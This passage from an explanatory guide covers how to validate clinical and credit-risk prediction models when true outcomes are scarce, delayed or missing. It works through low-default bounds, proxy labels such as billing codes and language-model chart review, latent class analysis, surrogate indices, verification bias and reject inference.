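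A single year's rate is a poor target for adjusting predictions. In the São Paulo example, defaults on small-business loans rose from 1.8% to 4.3% in about two years, so a lender that had scaled its score to the earlier rate would have expected fewer than half the defaults it got. Partly for this reason, the international banking rules in Basel II require banks to use at least five years of data.

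### Portfolios with few or no defaults

Some lenders have local results but no defaults in them. The observed default rate is then zero, which nobody would believe. Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, propose using the highest default rate that the results do not rule out. If each of 300 loans defaults independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no defaults is (1 − p)^300. At 95% confidence, the upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

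p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

Most portfolios contain several risk grades, and Pluto and Tasche assume that the grades are ordered correctly by risk. In their example, grade A has 100 borrowers, B has 400 and C, the riskiest, has 300. Since A cannot be riskier than the others, they calculate its bound from all 800 borrowers, which gives 0.37%. B's bound uses the 700 borrowers in B and C and is 0.43%. C's bound uses only its own 300 and is 0.99%.

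When there are few defaults, the bound for every grade can exceed the portfolio's actual default rate. If B has two defaults and C has one, the bounds are 0.97%, 1.10% and 1.57%, although only 0.375% of borrowers defaulted. Scaling the bounds so that their average across borrowers matches that rate gives 0.29%, 0.33% and 0.47%, but removes the safety margin the method was meant to provide. Pluto and Tasche prefer to scale to an upper bound on the whole portfolio's default rate, which gives 0.74%, 0.84% and 1.22%.

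The independence assumption is the main weakness, because borrowers share an economy. Suppose the default rate is 0.5% in four years out of five and 13% in the fifth, which averages 3%. If defaults were independent at 3% every year, the chance of no defaults among 300 loans would be about 1 in 10,000. With this mix of good and bad years, it is 18%. One year without defaults may therefore mean only that it was a good year, and 300 loans from that year provide far less evidence than 300 independent trials.

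Pluto and Tasche allow for this by letting part of each borrower's fortunes depend on a common factor. With a correlation of 12%, the lowest value in Basel II's formula for corporate loans, the bound for the 300 borrowers in grade C nearly triples:

| Confidence level | 50% | 75% | 95% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent defaults | 0.23% | 0.46% | 0.99% | 2.28% |
| Correlated defaults | 0.37% | 0.92% | 2.78% | 9.84% |

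More years of data lower the bound considerably. If the same borrowers had no defaults in five years, the 95% upper bound on their default rate, allowing for correlated defaults, would be 0.37%.

The table also shows how much the result depends on the confidence level, which the bank has to choose. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011) proposes a method that avoids this choice. The paper notes that critics find the original method too conservative, though practitioners seem to use it widely.

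The bounds can contradict the assumed order of the grades. In an example with 1,500 borrowers in four grades, *Probabilistic Overview of Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (2023) finds that the bound for the riskiest grade is lower than the bound for the next-riskiest. Pluto and Tasche suggest raising the number of defaults in the riskier grade until the order is right, but only if the bank has made sure that its ranking is correct, which a lender using a score from another market cannot be sure of.

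Pluto and Tasche designed the method for very safe borrowers, such as governments and banks. The hypothetical lender expects 5% of its safer group to default, or 15 out of 300. If 300 completed loans showed no defaults, the lender should suspect a fault in its records. If the records were correct, even the 2.78% bound would be well below the 8% default rate at which the lender starts to lose money, but the bound would apply only to people like those it had funded.

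### What a correct average can hide

Suppose the lender's score predicts an average default risk of 8% for both younger and older applicants, and 8% of all applicants default. Younger applicants make up 40% of the total and default at a rate of 2%, while older applicants default at a rate of 12%. The score then matches the overall default rate but overestimates the risk for younger applicants and underestimates it for older ones. The lender would turn away good younger customers and lose money on older ones.

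This happens in practice. Lim, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations*, recalibrated an American heart-risk model on one Singapore study, separately by sex and ethnic group, and tested it on another:

| Group | Predicted events | Observed events | Predicted / observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese men | 163 | 125 | 1.30 |
| Chinese women | 75 | 50 | 1.49 |
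| Malay men | 239 | 233 | 1.03 |
| Malay women | 112 | 151 | 0.74 |
| Indian men | 202 | 208 | 0.97 |
| Indian women | 115 | 110 | 1.05 |
| Everyone | 906 | 880 | 1.03 |

The predicted total was within 3% of the observed total, but the model predicted 50% more events than occurred in Chinese women and 25% fewer than occurred in Malay women. The second study's participants were older and more often had diabetes, so even separate totals for each group did not carry over fully from one Singapore study to the other. An Asia-Pacific version of SCORE2, which uses one adjustment for all of Singapore, had looked satisfactory in an earlier test on a mixed group, but Lim and colleagues found that it predicted more than twice the observed risk for the three fifths of Chinese participants at lowest risk.

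Errors at low and high predicted risk can also cancel out. *Performance of the SCORE and Globorisk cardiovascular risk prediction models* tested a version of Globorisk that needs no blood test on patients in Dutch general practice. The model predicted that 7.8% would have an event within ten years, and 7.9% did. But its C index was 0.54, barely better than chance, and its predictions were off by about 8 percentage points on average. Comparing the overall rates could not have revealed these errors, and adjusting the predictions to match the observed overall rate could not have fixed them.

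In Sri Lanka, *Validation of the World Health Organization/ International Society of Hypertension (WHO/ISH)* tested an older set of WHO charts. Within ten years, 23% of people with a predicted risk of 40% or more had an event, compared with 7% of those with a predicted risk below 10%. Lowering every prediction enough to correct the top group would make the bottom group's predictions too low.

Totals for smaller groups can correct some of these errors. If local banks report default rates by age, the lender can adjust its predictions for younger and older applicants separately, which would correct the 8% predictions in the example to 2% and 12%. A hospital can do the same with a survey that reports disease by age and sex. To check whether the model ranks people correctly within each group, the validator still needs information about individuals.

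## Using stand-in outcomes (proxy labels)

Before the true outcomes are known, a validator can check a model person by person against a proxy label, something already on record that usually accompanies the outcome. The hospital can look up which patients have a billing code for the disease, and the lender can see who has missed a payment. Every proxy mislabels some people, and the effect on the model's measured performance depends on which people are mislabeled.

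### What each stand-in misses

| Stand-in | Whom it misses | Whom it wrongly includes |
|---|---|---|
| Billing code | Patients whose disease nobody coded | Patients coded on suspicion |
| Treatment given | Untreated patients | Patients treated as a precaution |
| Expert panel | Cases with little on record | Cases the experts misjudge |
| Second test | Cases that test fails to detect | Its false alarms |
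| Chart review by a language model | Anything nobody wrote down | Notes it misreads |
| First missed payment | Borrowers who default later | People who forgot, or whose transfer failed |
| 30 days overdue | Borrowers who default later | People who catch up |
| Default on another lender's loan | People with no other loan | People who pay one lender and not the other |

Billing codes can miss most cases. In *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis*, only 30.7% of severe sepsis cases had the right code, and 5.5% did when the chart never named sepsis. Sicker patients were more likely to get the code, so the coded cases were not a random sample.

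Some cases are unclear even to someone who reads the whole record. *Exposure to autoimmune disorders is associated with increased Alzheimer's disease risk* compared billing codes with the notes of 50 patients. Among the 40 whose notes made the diagnosis clear, 82% of those with an Alzheimer's code had the disease. The other ten had dementia of an uncertain type, and that share could be from 60% to 90% depending on how the researchers counted them. Experts also disagree. In *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED*, pairs of physicians judging whether an emergency department had missed a diagnosis agreed on 77% to 93% of cases.

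Lending proxies are available early, but they mix future defaulters with people who are briefly short of money. If the invented lender spreads its loans evenly over the first year, about 1,500 will be at least six months old when the year ends. Suppose 75 of those borrowers will default within 12 months, and 60 of the 75 have already been 30 days overdue, along with 100 others who will catch up. Using 30 days overdue as the proxy would then identify 80% of the defaulters, but only 38% of the borrowers identified would default.

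### Chart review by language models

Large language models can read a patient's notes and record whether they describe a disease. On some tasks, they now agree with human reviewers about as often as the reviewers agree with each other. In *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models*, a model marked which of 404 signs and symptoms appeared in admission notes. Its agreement with a physician, corrected for chance, was 0.69, compared with 0.73 between two physicians. The model found only 70% of the symptoms that the physician had marked. Its 99.3% accuracy is misleading because most of the 404 symptoms are absent from any one note.

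Other studies report similar or better results. *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* reports near human-level agreement for GPT-5.2 on 100 notes. In *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, a specialised model did better than human adjudicators at judging deaths, hospital stays and medication use from 1,046 accounts of follow-up calls. Boussina, Allison and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, report 92% agreement with experts on whether doctors had followed a sepsis checklist. The experts were reviewing the model's verdicts, which may have raised that figure.

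Tests on larger and more varied sets of records gave lower figures. *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction* (Martin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used open models to repeat a human chart review of 10,659 adults in Calgary. The largest model found 96% of the conditions, but about 30% of those it reported were not in the human review. *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on 380 notes from two American institutions, and the best had F1 scores just above 0.70.

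*Large language models for cancer registry abstraction* (Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with professional cancer registrars for 5,939 patients. The best models scored about 0.8 on items such as cancer stage, but gave the exact date of diagnosis or treatment only about 55% of the time, and a date within 30 days about 85% of the time. An error of a few weeks matters to a validator, who needs to know whether the disease began before or after the prediction.

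Most of these models date from 2023 to 2025. Mukherjee and colleagues found that newer and larger models did better, mainly because they produced fewer false positives, so today's strongest models would probably score higher. But no model can find a diagnosis in records it wasn't given. *Performance of a large language model for identifying central line-associated bloodstream infections* tested a model on 40 cases, giving it only the two latest progress notes and the blood cultures. The model correctly ruled out the infection in 7 of the 20 patients who didn't have it, and in 15 when the researchers supplied the missing information.

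### Testing a proxy, and carrying the test over

A validator can measure a proxy's errors wherever both the proxy and the truth exist, perhaps at the hospital that built the model:

1. Collect people who have a confirmed outcome, whether or not the proxy marks them.
2. Calculate the proxy's sensitivity and specificity, as for a model.
3. Repeat this separately for people the model flags and people it does not, and for each large group of patients or borrowers.
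4. Ask whether whatever caused the errors works the same way in the new place.

Step 1 is easy to get wrong. Larghero, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interstitial lung disease with large language models*, compared language models with 20 published rules for finding a group of lung diseases in insurance claims. Two lung specialists decided which patients had one of these diseases. All 309 patients already had a billing code for one, so the study can measure how often a patient with a code has the disease, but not how many cases were never coded.

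Step 4 is necessary because where a disease is rarer, a smaller share of the people a proxy marks have it, as with the people the model flags. Suppose a proxy has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. For every 10,000 people in the source population, it marks 900 sick people and 450 healthy ones, so 67% of the people it marks are sick. For every 10,000 people at the invented hospital, it marks 180 sick people and 490 healthy ones, so only 27% are sick.

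Sensitivity and specificity may not carry over either. *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model Case Identification Strategy* reports a search for patients with an allergic disease of the gullet. In the development set, billing codes alone found 75% of cases, and codes plus a language model found 91%. In the validation set, the codes alone found 86% and the language model alone found 75% or 81%, depending on how the researchers used it. The samples were small, so part of the reversal may be chance.

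Other models lose less performance when moved to a new setting. In *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models*, a model fine-tuned on notes from Bern scored 0.92 there and 0.88 on American notes. But an average can hide a serious loss. In *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, one model found every mention of suicidal thoughts in one set of notes and 80% in another.

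The reference data used for testing also contains errors. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* found that about 7.5% of the routine data used as the correct answers did not match a manual review.

### Independent errors make a good model look bad

Suppose the hospital compares its model with the proxy above, and the proxy's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. The model flags 144 (80%) of the 180 sick patients the proxy marks and 49 (10%) of the 490 healthy patients the proxy marks. It would therefore appear to catch 193 of 670 cases, a sensitivity of 29%, although its true sensitivity is 80%.

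The error comes mostly from the proxy's imperfect specificity. A proxy that found every sick patient but marked 5% of healthy ones would give 30%, while one that found 90% of sick patients but marked only 1% of healthy ones would give 55%.

The same dilution can hide a drug's side effects. Larghero and colleagues considered a drug that triples the odds of lung disease. The odds would appear to rise by a factor of only 1.07 with the best published rule that did not require a specialist's code, and by 2.67 with a language model reading both claims and notes. A study would need about 27,200 patients to detect the effect with the rule and 591 with the language model.

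A validator who knows the proxy's error rates can undo the dilution by applying the Rogan–Gladen formula separately to flagged and unflagged patients. The proxy marks 193 of the hospital's 1,140 flagged patients and 477 of the other 8,860. The formula estimates 160 and 40 sick patients from these counts, which gives the correct sensitivity of 80%. But if the proxy's local specificity is 0.94 and the hospital assumes 0.95, the same calculation gives a sensitivity of 54%. The estimated positive predictive value rises only from 14% to 15%, because it depends much less on the large group of unflagged patients.

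### Shared errors make a bad model look good

The correction fails if the proxy and the model make the same mistakes. Suppose doctors see the model's flags and the proxy is the diagnosis they record. They record the disease in half of the healthy patients who were flagged, and miss it in half of the sick patients who were not. The proxy's overall sensitivity is still 0.90 and its specificity is still 0.95:

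| | True outcome | Proxy, independent errors | Proxy, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, counted as sick | 160 | 193 | 650 |
| Not flagged, counted as sick | 40 | 477 | 20 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 29% | 97% |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 14% | 17% | 57% |

The hospital wants at least 20% of flagged patients to have the disease, so it would accept the model based on the last column. The Rogan–Gladen correction would make the estimate worse, raising the positive predictive value to 61%. Only step 3 of the test would reveal the problem, because the proxy labels as diseased half of the healthy patients the model flagged and none of the healthy patients it did not flag.

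A proxy's errors can coincide with the model's even when nobody sees the model's score. For example, severe sepsis cases are more likely to be coded, and a model also finds them more easily. Suppose a hospital has 100 severe and 100 mild cases, and the model finds 95 of the severe ones and 65 of the mild ones. If 50 severe and 10 mild patients have a code, the model will appear to catch about 90% of cases when checked against the codes, although it actually catches 80%. Errors can also coincide when the proxy and the model share an input, as in the appendicitis study.

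Trying to improve a proxy may also change what it measures. Boussina and colleagues randomly assigned emergency doctors to get prompt feedback on whether they had followed the sepsis checklist. Compliance was 83% with feedback and 70% without. Deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly, but the trial was too small to rule out a difference. Most of the gain in compliance came from an item on giving fluids, which a doctor can also satisfy by writing down why a patient should have less. A validator who used compliance to measure quality of care could therefore mistake a change in record-keeping for better treatment.

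### Health costs as a label for health need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial program that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. At the hospital studied, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered their other patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

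The program's developers wanted to find patients with the greatest health needs. Need is hard to measure, so they trained the program to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, using inputs that did not include race.

The program was sound as a predictor of cost. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, they found that Black patients at the cut-off for automatic entry had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and worse-controlled diabetes.

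The reason was that the health system spent about $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers cite barriers to care, such as transport and time off work, and lower trust between Black patients and doctors. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understated Black patients' needs. In a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed, the Black share of those chosen rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

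They also trained three new models on the same inputs, changing only the label:

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The first two columns of figures differ only modestly, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have shown how much the choice of label mattered. Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the program, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

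The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The new label is still a proxy because it counts a chronic condition only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people who see doctors less often may look healthier than they are. The laboratory results were a useful second check because they measured the disease more directly, but they were available only for patients who had the tests.

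### Two imperfect tests and no truth

Latent class analysis estimates the accuracy of several imperfect tests together, treating each person's true condition as unknown. Hui and Walter introduced the best-known version in 1980, and veterinary researchers use it often. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* gives its three assumptions:

- The disease is more common in one population than in the other.
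- Each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both.
- The tests' errors are independent once the true condition is known.

For a validator, the model itself can be one of the tests. Suppose the hospital compares the model's flags with the proxy among its 10,000 ordinary patients and among 1,000 patients of a specialist clinic:

| | Ordinary patients | Clinic patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, proxy positive | 193 | 148 |
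| Flagged, proxy negative | 947 | 92 |
| Not flagged, proxy positive | 477 | 72 |
| Not flagged, proxy negative | 8,383 | 688 |

Each column has a known total, so it supplies three independent numbers, six in all. There are also six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two disease rates. Writing p for a population's disease rate, the share of people positive on both tests is:

share = sensitivity 1 × sensitivity 2 × p + (1 − specificity 1) × (1 − specificity 2) × (1 − p)

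The other cells have similar formulas. Solving them gives a sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.90 for the model, 0.90 and 0.95 for the proxy, and disease rates of 2% and 20%, without any confirmed diagnoses. There is a second solution with the sick and the healthy swapped, which the validator rules out by assuming that both tests are better than guessing.

According to *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies*, two tests are independent if, once an animal's disease status is known, the result of one gives no further information about the result of the other. Suppose that inflammation from other causes can trigger both the model and the proxy, so that the model flags half of the healthy patients whom the proxy marks instead of a tenth. Each test's true accuracy is unchanged, but 389 ordinary patients are positive on both instead of 193. The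 analysis then estimates the hospital's disease rate at 5.2%, the model's specificity at 0.92 and the proxy's at 0.98. It implies that 36% of flagged patients are sick, but the true figure is 14%.

Six unknowns can fit six numbers exactly whether or not the assumption holds, so a validator can't detect a violation from the data. Three tests in two populations would supply 14 numbers for eight unknowns. A validator could then compare the observed agreement between each pair of tests with the agreement the analysis predicts. *Bayesian Latent Class Models in Malaria Diagnosis* describes this check and several others.

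The independence assumption often fails in practice. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that tests may measure the same substance, or may all work better on severe disease, and that ignoring this biases the results. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* therefore includes terms for the dependence between two antibody tests. Such terms add unknowns, so the results depend more on the researcher's judgement. *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae* states that the estimates always depend to some extent on the model chosen.

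The second assumption would also be a problem for the hospital, because the clinic's patients are probably sicker, which may make their disease easier for both tests to detect. The hospital should choose a proxy that works differently from its model. If the model reads scans, a blood test is a better proxy than a second program that reads the same scans.

### Outcomes that take years

If an outcome takes years, several early signals together may predict it better than any one of them. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine such signals into one number, the average final outcome among people with the same early signals and characteristics. The lender could take these averages from the source population and apply them to its 1,500 six-month-old loans:

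| Payment record after six months | Source borrowers who default within 12 months | Local loans | Expected defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never late | 1% | 1,200 | 12 |
| Late, then caught up | 10% | 220 | 22 |
| Still behind | 60% | 80 | 48 |
| Total | | 1,500 | 82 |

The expected default rate is 5.5%, below the lender's limit of 8%. This calculation assumes comparability, meaning that local borrowers have the same default risk as borrowers elsewhere with the same early payment record. If instead 20% of local borrowers who caught up defaulted, and 90% of those still behind, the rate would be 8.5%, above the limit.

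Comparability is enough for checking predictions. Athey and colleagues wanted to estimate the effect of a treatment on the final outcome, which needs two more assumptions. People who got the treatment must be comparable with those who did not, as in a randomised trial. The treatment must also affect the final outcome only through the early signals, an assumption called surrogacy. Neither dataset can be used to test surrogacy, because one lacks the final outcome and the other does not record who was treated.

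"The Surrogate Index" tests a method for estimating long-term effects from short-term outcomes on a job-training trial in Riverside, California, hiding the trial's later results and using data from three other Californian sites. Six quarters of employment records were enough to closely estimate the effect on employment over nine years. The paper suggests building a library of early outcomes that have predicted long-term effects in many trials.

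*Estimating long term treatment effects* tested the method more broadly, on nine long trials in poorer countries, and found less favourable results. The method underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, and better prediction in the source data did not reduce this bias.

Combining signals still seems better than using them raw. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, a company chose which customers to target. Estimates from the combined index soon matched those based on actual 18-month revenue, but a policy fitted directly to one to six months of revenue did not do detectably better than the company's existing policy. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), which covers 200 experiments at Netflix, concludes that the gain from running more and shorter tests probably outweighs the loss in reliability.

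The method can also get the direction of an effect wrong. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the surrogate paradox, in which a change raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention. This can happen when an unrecorded cause affects both. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method designed to handle such causes.

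### When a proxy can support a decision

A poor result against a proxy justifies stopping only if the proxy's own errors cannot explain it. The hospital should first calculate what result a good enough model would get. If 20% of flagged patients were sick, as required, a proxy with independent errors would mark 22% of flagged patients as sick. The hospital finds 17%, and with 1,140 flagged patients, chance could shift that figure by only about two points either way. If the proxy's specificity is 0.95, the model could meet the requirement only if the proxy missed more than a third of sick patients. The hospital therefore has good grounds to stop, but it would not if its proxy were a billing code as incomplete as the one for sepsis.

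A poor result is also convincing when the proxy's known faults make the model look better than it is. If doctors saw the flags and still recorded the disease in few flagged patients, the true figure is probably even lower. In lending, a loan that has met the definition of default still counts as a default in the final total. If 130 of the 1,500 loans have defaulted after six months, the 12-month rate will be at least 8.7%, and the lender can stop without waiting for the full 12 months.

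Validating a model against a proxy requires more checks, because errors shared by the proxy and the model can make any model look good. The people who create the proxy should not see the model's score, and the model should not use the proxy, or anything that helped decide it, as an input. Someone should have measured the proxy's errors in a place with similar patients and records. The validation result should hold within each large group and against a second proxy with different faults. A small random sample of confirmed diagnoses can test most of these conditions directly. A proxy that fails some of them may still set limits on how good or bad the model could be.

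The lender's 5.5% depends mainly on what happens to borrowers who are still behind at six months. By month 13 the lender will have final outcomes for only about 13 of these borrowers, but by month 15 it will have about 40, enough to tell a 60% default rate from a 90% one.

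## When outcomes exist only for people who were tested or given a loan

By the end of its second year, the invented lender will know the outcomes of all 3,000 loans it made. Suppose 150 borrowers (5%) defaulted. The lender will still have no outcomes for the 7,000 applicants who got no loan, just as the hospital has none for patients its doctors never sent for the confirming test.

Lenders call attempts to fill in the missing outcomes of rejected applicants reject inference, and the problem has the same structure as verification bias in medicine. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, write the recorded outcome as the true outcome multiplied by a past decision, which is 1 for a person who got the test or the loan and 0 for anyone else. A recorded zero for disease can therefore mean "healthy" or "never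 tested", and a hospital that counts every zero as healthy will make its model look better at finding disease than it is.

An untested patient either has the disease or does not, so the hospital can still find out, but whether a rejected applicant would have defaulted is hypothetical, and the lender could find out only by making the loan.

### Missing at random and missing not at random

Whether a correction can work depends on why the outcomes are missing. They are missing at random if, among people with the same recorded inputs X, the chance of seeing the outcome does not depend on the outcome Y:

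P(seen given X and Y) = P(seen given X)

*Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection* (Banasik and Crook, 2007) shows that this is equivalent to assuming that funded and unfunded applicants with the same inputs have the same risk. This is the same-risk condition from the earlier calculations, with funded applicants as the source and all applicants as the target. If the condition fails, the outcomes are missing not at random.

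Loan officers can easily break the assumption that people with the same records have the same risk whether or not they were selected. Suppose two applicants have identical records, and an officer turns down the one who could not explain where his income came from. If such judgments have any value, funded applicants will be safer on average than unfunded ones with the same records. When doctors test the patients who look most ill, tested patients will tend to be sicker than untested ones with the same records.

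Outcomes may not be missing at random even when past decisions followed a fixed rule. Banasik and Crook give the example of a county court judgment, a British court order to pay a debt. If the old rule rejected everyone with a judgment and the new model omits judgments, unfunded applicants will be riskier than funded ones with the same model inputs.

The validator can avoid this problem if the judgments are still on file. In *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova consider records that contain everything behind past decisions, including facts the model cannot use. Staff on a child-abuse hotline, for example, act on what callers tell them, but the risk model cannot process the call in time. Coston and colleagues calculate the model's error from the full record, using a doubly robust estimator like the one described earlier. A lender should therefore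 keep everything its officers saw, including fields its score ignores.

### Correcting for untested patients

The usual medical correction, by Begg and Greenes, assumes that the decision to test depended only on the model's result. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer:

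| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 400 |
| Patients who had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Cancers found | 50 | 5 |
| Share of biopsies that found cancer | 67% | 12.5% |
| Estimated cancers among all patients | 67 | 50 |

Among biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%, and its specificity was 58%. The correction takes the cancer rate among biopsied patients with each scan result and applies it to everyone with that result. This gives 67 cancers with an abnormal scan and 50 with a normal one, so sensitivity falls to 57% (67 / 117) and specificity rises to 91%. The positive predictive value stays at 67% because it uses only patients with abnormal scans.

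The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on the five cancers found after a normal scan, because each one stands for ten. It would be 77% with two such cancers, 87% with one and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers found published results that were just as fragile. A study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% from 435 women, but a single missed case would have lowered it to 70%. In a study of heart scans with 32 missed cases, however, a few more or fewer made little difference.

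In a simulated screening study of 5,000 people, the true AUC was 0.75 and 10% of people had the confirming test, most of them high scorers. The corrected AUC was right on average, but it fell between 0.58 and 0.86 in 95% of repetitions. A study of 100 people who all had the confirming test would have been about as precise.

Doctors often use more than one result to decide whom to test, so *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the correction to three screening tests in a prostate cancer study. Splitting patients by several results makes the assumption more believable but leaves fewer confirmed cases in each group.

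### Guessing how rejected applicants would have repaid

Lenders have three main methods of reject inference. Suppose the score puts 9,000 of the invented lender's applicants in a safer group and the other 1,000 in a riskier group, and all 3,000 loans went to the safer group.

Reweighting, which lenders also call augmentation, weights each borrower by 1 divided by their estimated chance of getting a loan. It assumes that outcomes are missing at random, and it cannot correct for the riskier group because the lender has no borrowers from that group to reweight.

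Parcelling sorts unfunded applicants into score bands and assigns each band a default rate, usually higher than that of funded borrowers with the same scores. If the lender assumes that unfunded applicants in the safer group are 1.5 times as risky as funded ones, it labels a random 7.5% of those 6,000 people as defaulters. For the riskier group, it has to use the source population's 30% rate. Adding the 150 defaults among funded borrowers to the 450 and 300 assigned to these two groups gives 900, or 9% of all applicants. The method corrects for outcomes missing not at random only if the 1.5 multiplier is right.

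Heckman's method, from economics, fits one equation for who gets a loan and another for who defaults, and allows the unexplained parts of the two to be correlated. If people who got a loan despite a low predicted chance of approval also repay better than expected, the method uses that pattern to correct the default equation. It assumes the unexplained parts follow a particular distribution, usually a bell curve, and in practice it also needs a variable that affects the lending decision but not repayment.

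Banasik and Crook could test two of these methods because a lender had at times accepted almost everyone and borne the cost. They ranked 9,668 English and Welsh applicants with an acceptance rule of their own, pretended that the lender had funded only the best fifth, and built models from that fifth:

| Model | AUC on all applicants |
|---|---|
| Best fifth, no correction | 0.782 |
| Best fifth, reweighted | 0.736 |
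| Best fifth, Heckman-type | 0.784 |
| Built on all applicants | 0.805 |

The uncorrected model had an AUC of 0.865 among applicants like those it was built on, so a lender checking only its own borrowers would have overestimated the model's performance. Reweighting made the model worse. The Heckman-type model and the same kind of model without the correction both had an AUC of 0.784.

The reweighting failed because it used the 167 accepted applicants whom the acceptance model expected to be rejected to represent all 5,157 rejected applicants. Only 10% of the 167 were bad payers, compared with 39% of the rejected applicants, presumably because each of the 167 had been accepted for a good reason.

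Most of the loss came from the threshold rather than the ranking. The model built on the best fifth classified 70.2% of all applicants correctly with its own threshold and 72.6% with a threshold set from the true overall repayment rate, compared with 73.7% for the model built on everyone. A lender that can find out the overall default rate can therefore recover about two thirds of the loss without reject inference. At the lender's normal threshold, which accepted two thirds of applicants, there was no loss.

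In *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993), Hand and Henley concluded that no reject inference method is reliable without outside information. The invented lender's records would contain 3,000 loans and 150 defaults whether its rejected applicants would have defaulted at 5% or at 15%. The same problem limits every estimate made without outcomes.

One proposed source of information is a shadow variable, something that predicts default but played no part in the lending decision once default risk and the other inputs are taken into account. Such a variable is hard to find because a lender trying to predict default will already be using anything that predicts it well. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalysed a published credit study and a much larger one and found no usable shadow variable in either.

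Scoring the rejected applicants with the model also does not show whether they would have repaid. *AI-BAAM* (2025), on a scorecard for small businesses in Malaysia, applied a model built on approved applicants to 264 rejected ones. The model rated 97% of them high risk, which the paper takes as evidence that the rejections were well founded. But this shows only that the model and the lender agree, and both could be wrong about the same people.

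### Bounds with few or no assumptions

A validator who doubts all these guesses can calculate the range of default rates consistent with the records. If none of the lender's 7,000 unfunded applicants would have defaulted, the default rate for all 10,000 is 150 / 10,000, or 1.5%. If all of them would have, it is 7,150 / 10,000, or 71.5%. The gap of 70 percentage points equals the share of applicants without a loan, so adding more applicants under the same lending policy would not narrow it.

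Real portfolios can leave the default rate even more uncertain. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses LendingClub's applications from 2012, which include 337,277 rejections and 53,367 completed loans, 8,644 of which defaulted. The default rate across all these applicants could be anywhere from 2.2%, if no rejected applicant would have defaulted, to 88.6%, if all of them would have. Also, the amount recorded for a funded loan may be what the lender agreed to after a reduction, while for a rejected application it is what the person asked for. Matching people on loan amount would therefore pair some who are not alike.

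A mild assumption narrows the range considerably. Suppose the invented lender's unfunded applicants would default at one to three times the funded rate, or 5% to 15%. Then 350 to 1,050 of them would default, and the overall rate would be between 5% and 12%. The lender loses money if more than 8% of its borrowers default, so lending to everyone would break even if unfunded applicants were about 1.9 times as risky as funded ones. Its loan officers can debate that ratio more easily than they can debate a model.

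Rambachan and colleagues turn several kinds of outside knowledge into such ranges. For each kind of applicant, they set a lower and an upper limit on how much riskier the unfunded are than the funded. The overall risk of people with inputs x is then:

risk(x) = risk among funded(x) + share unfunded(x) × difference(x)

With a difference of 0 to 10 points and 70% unfunded, this gives the same 5% to 12%. The limits can come from a judgement about ratios, as here, or from evidence.

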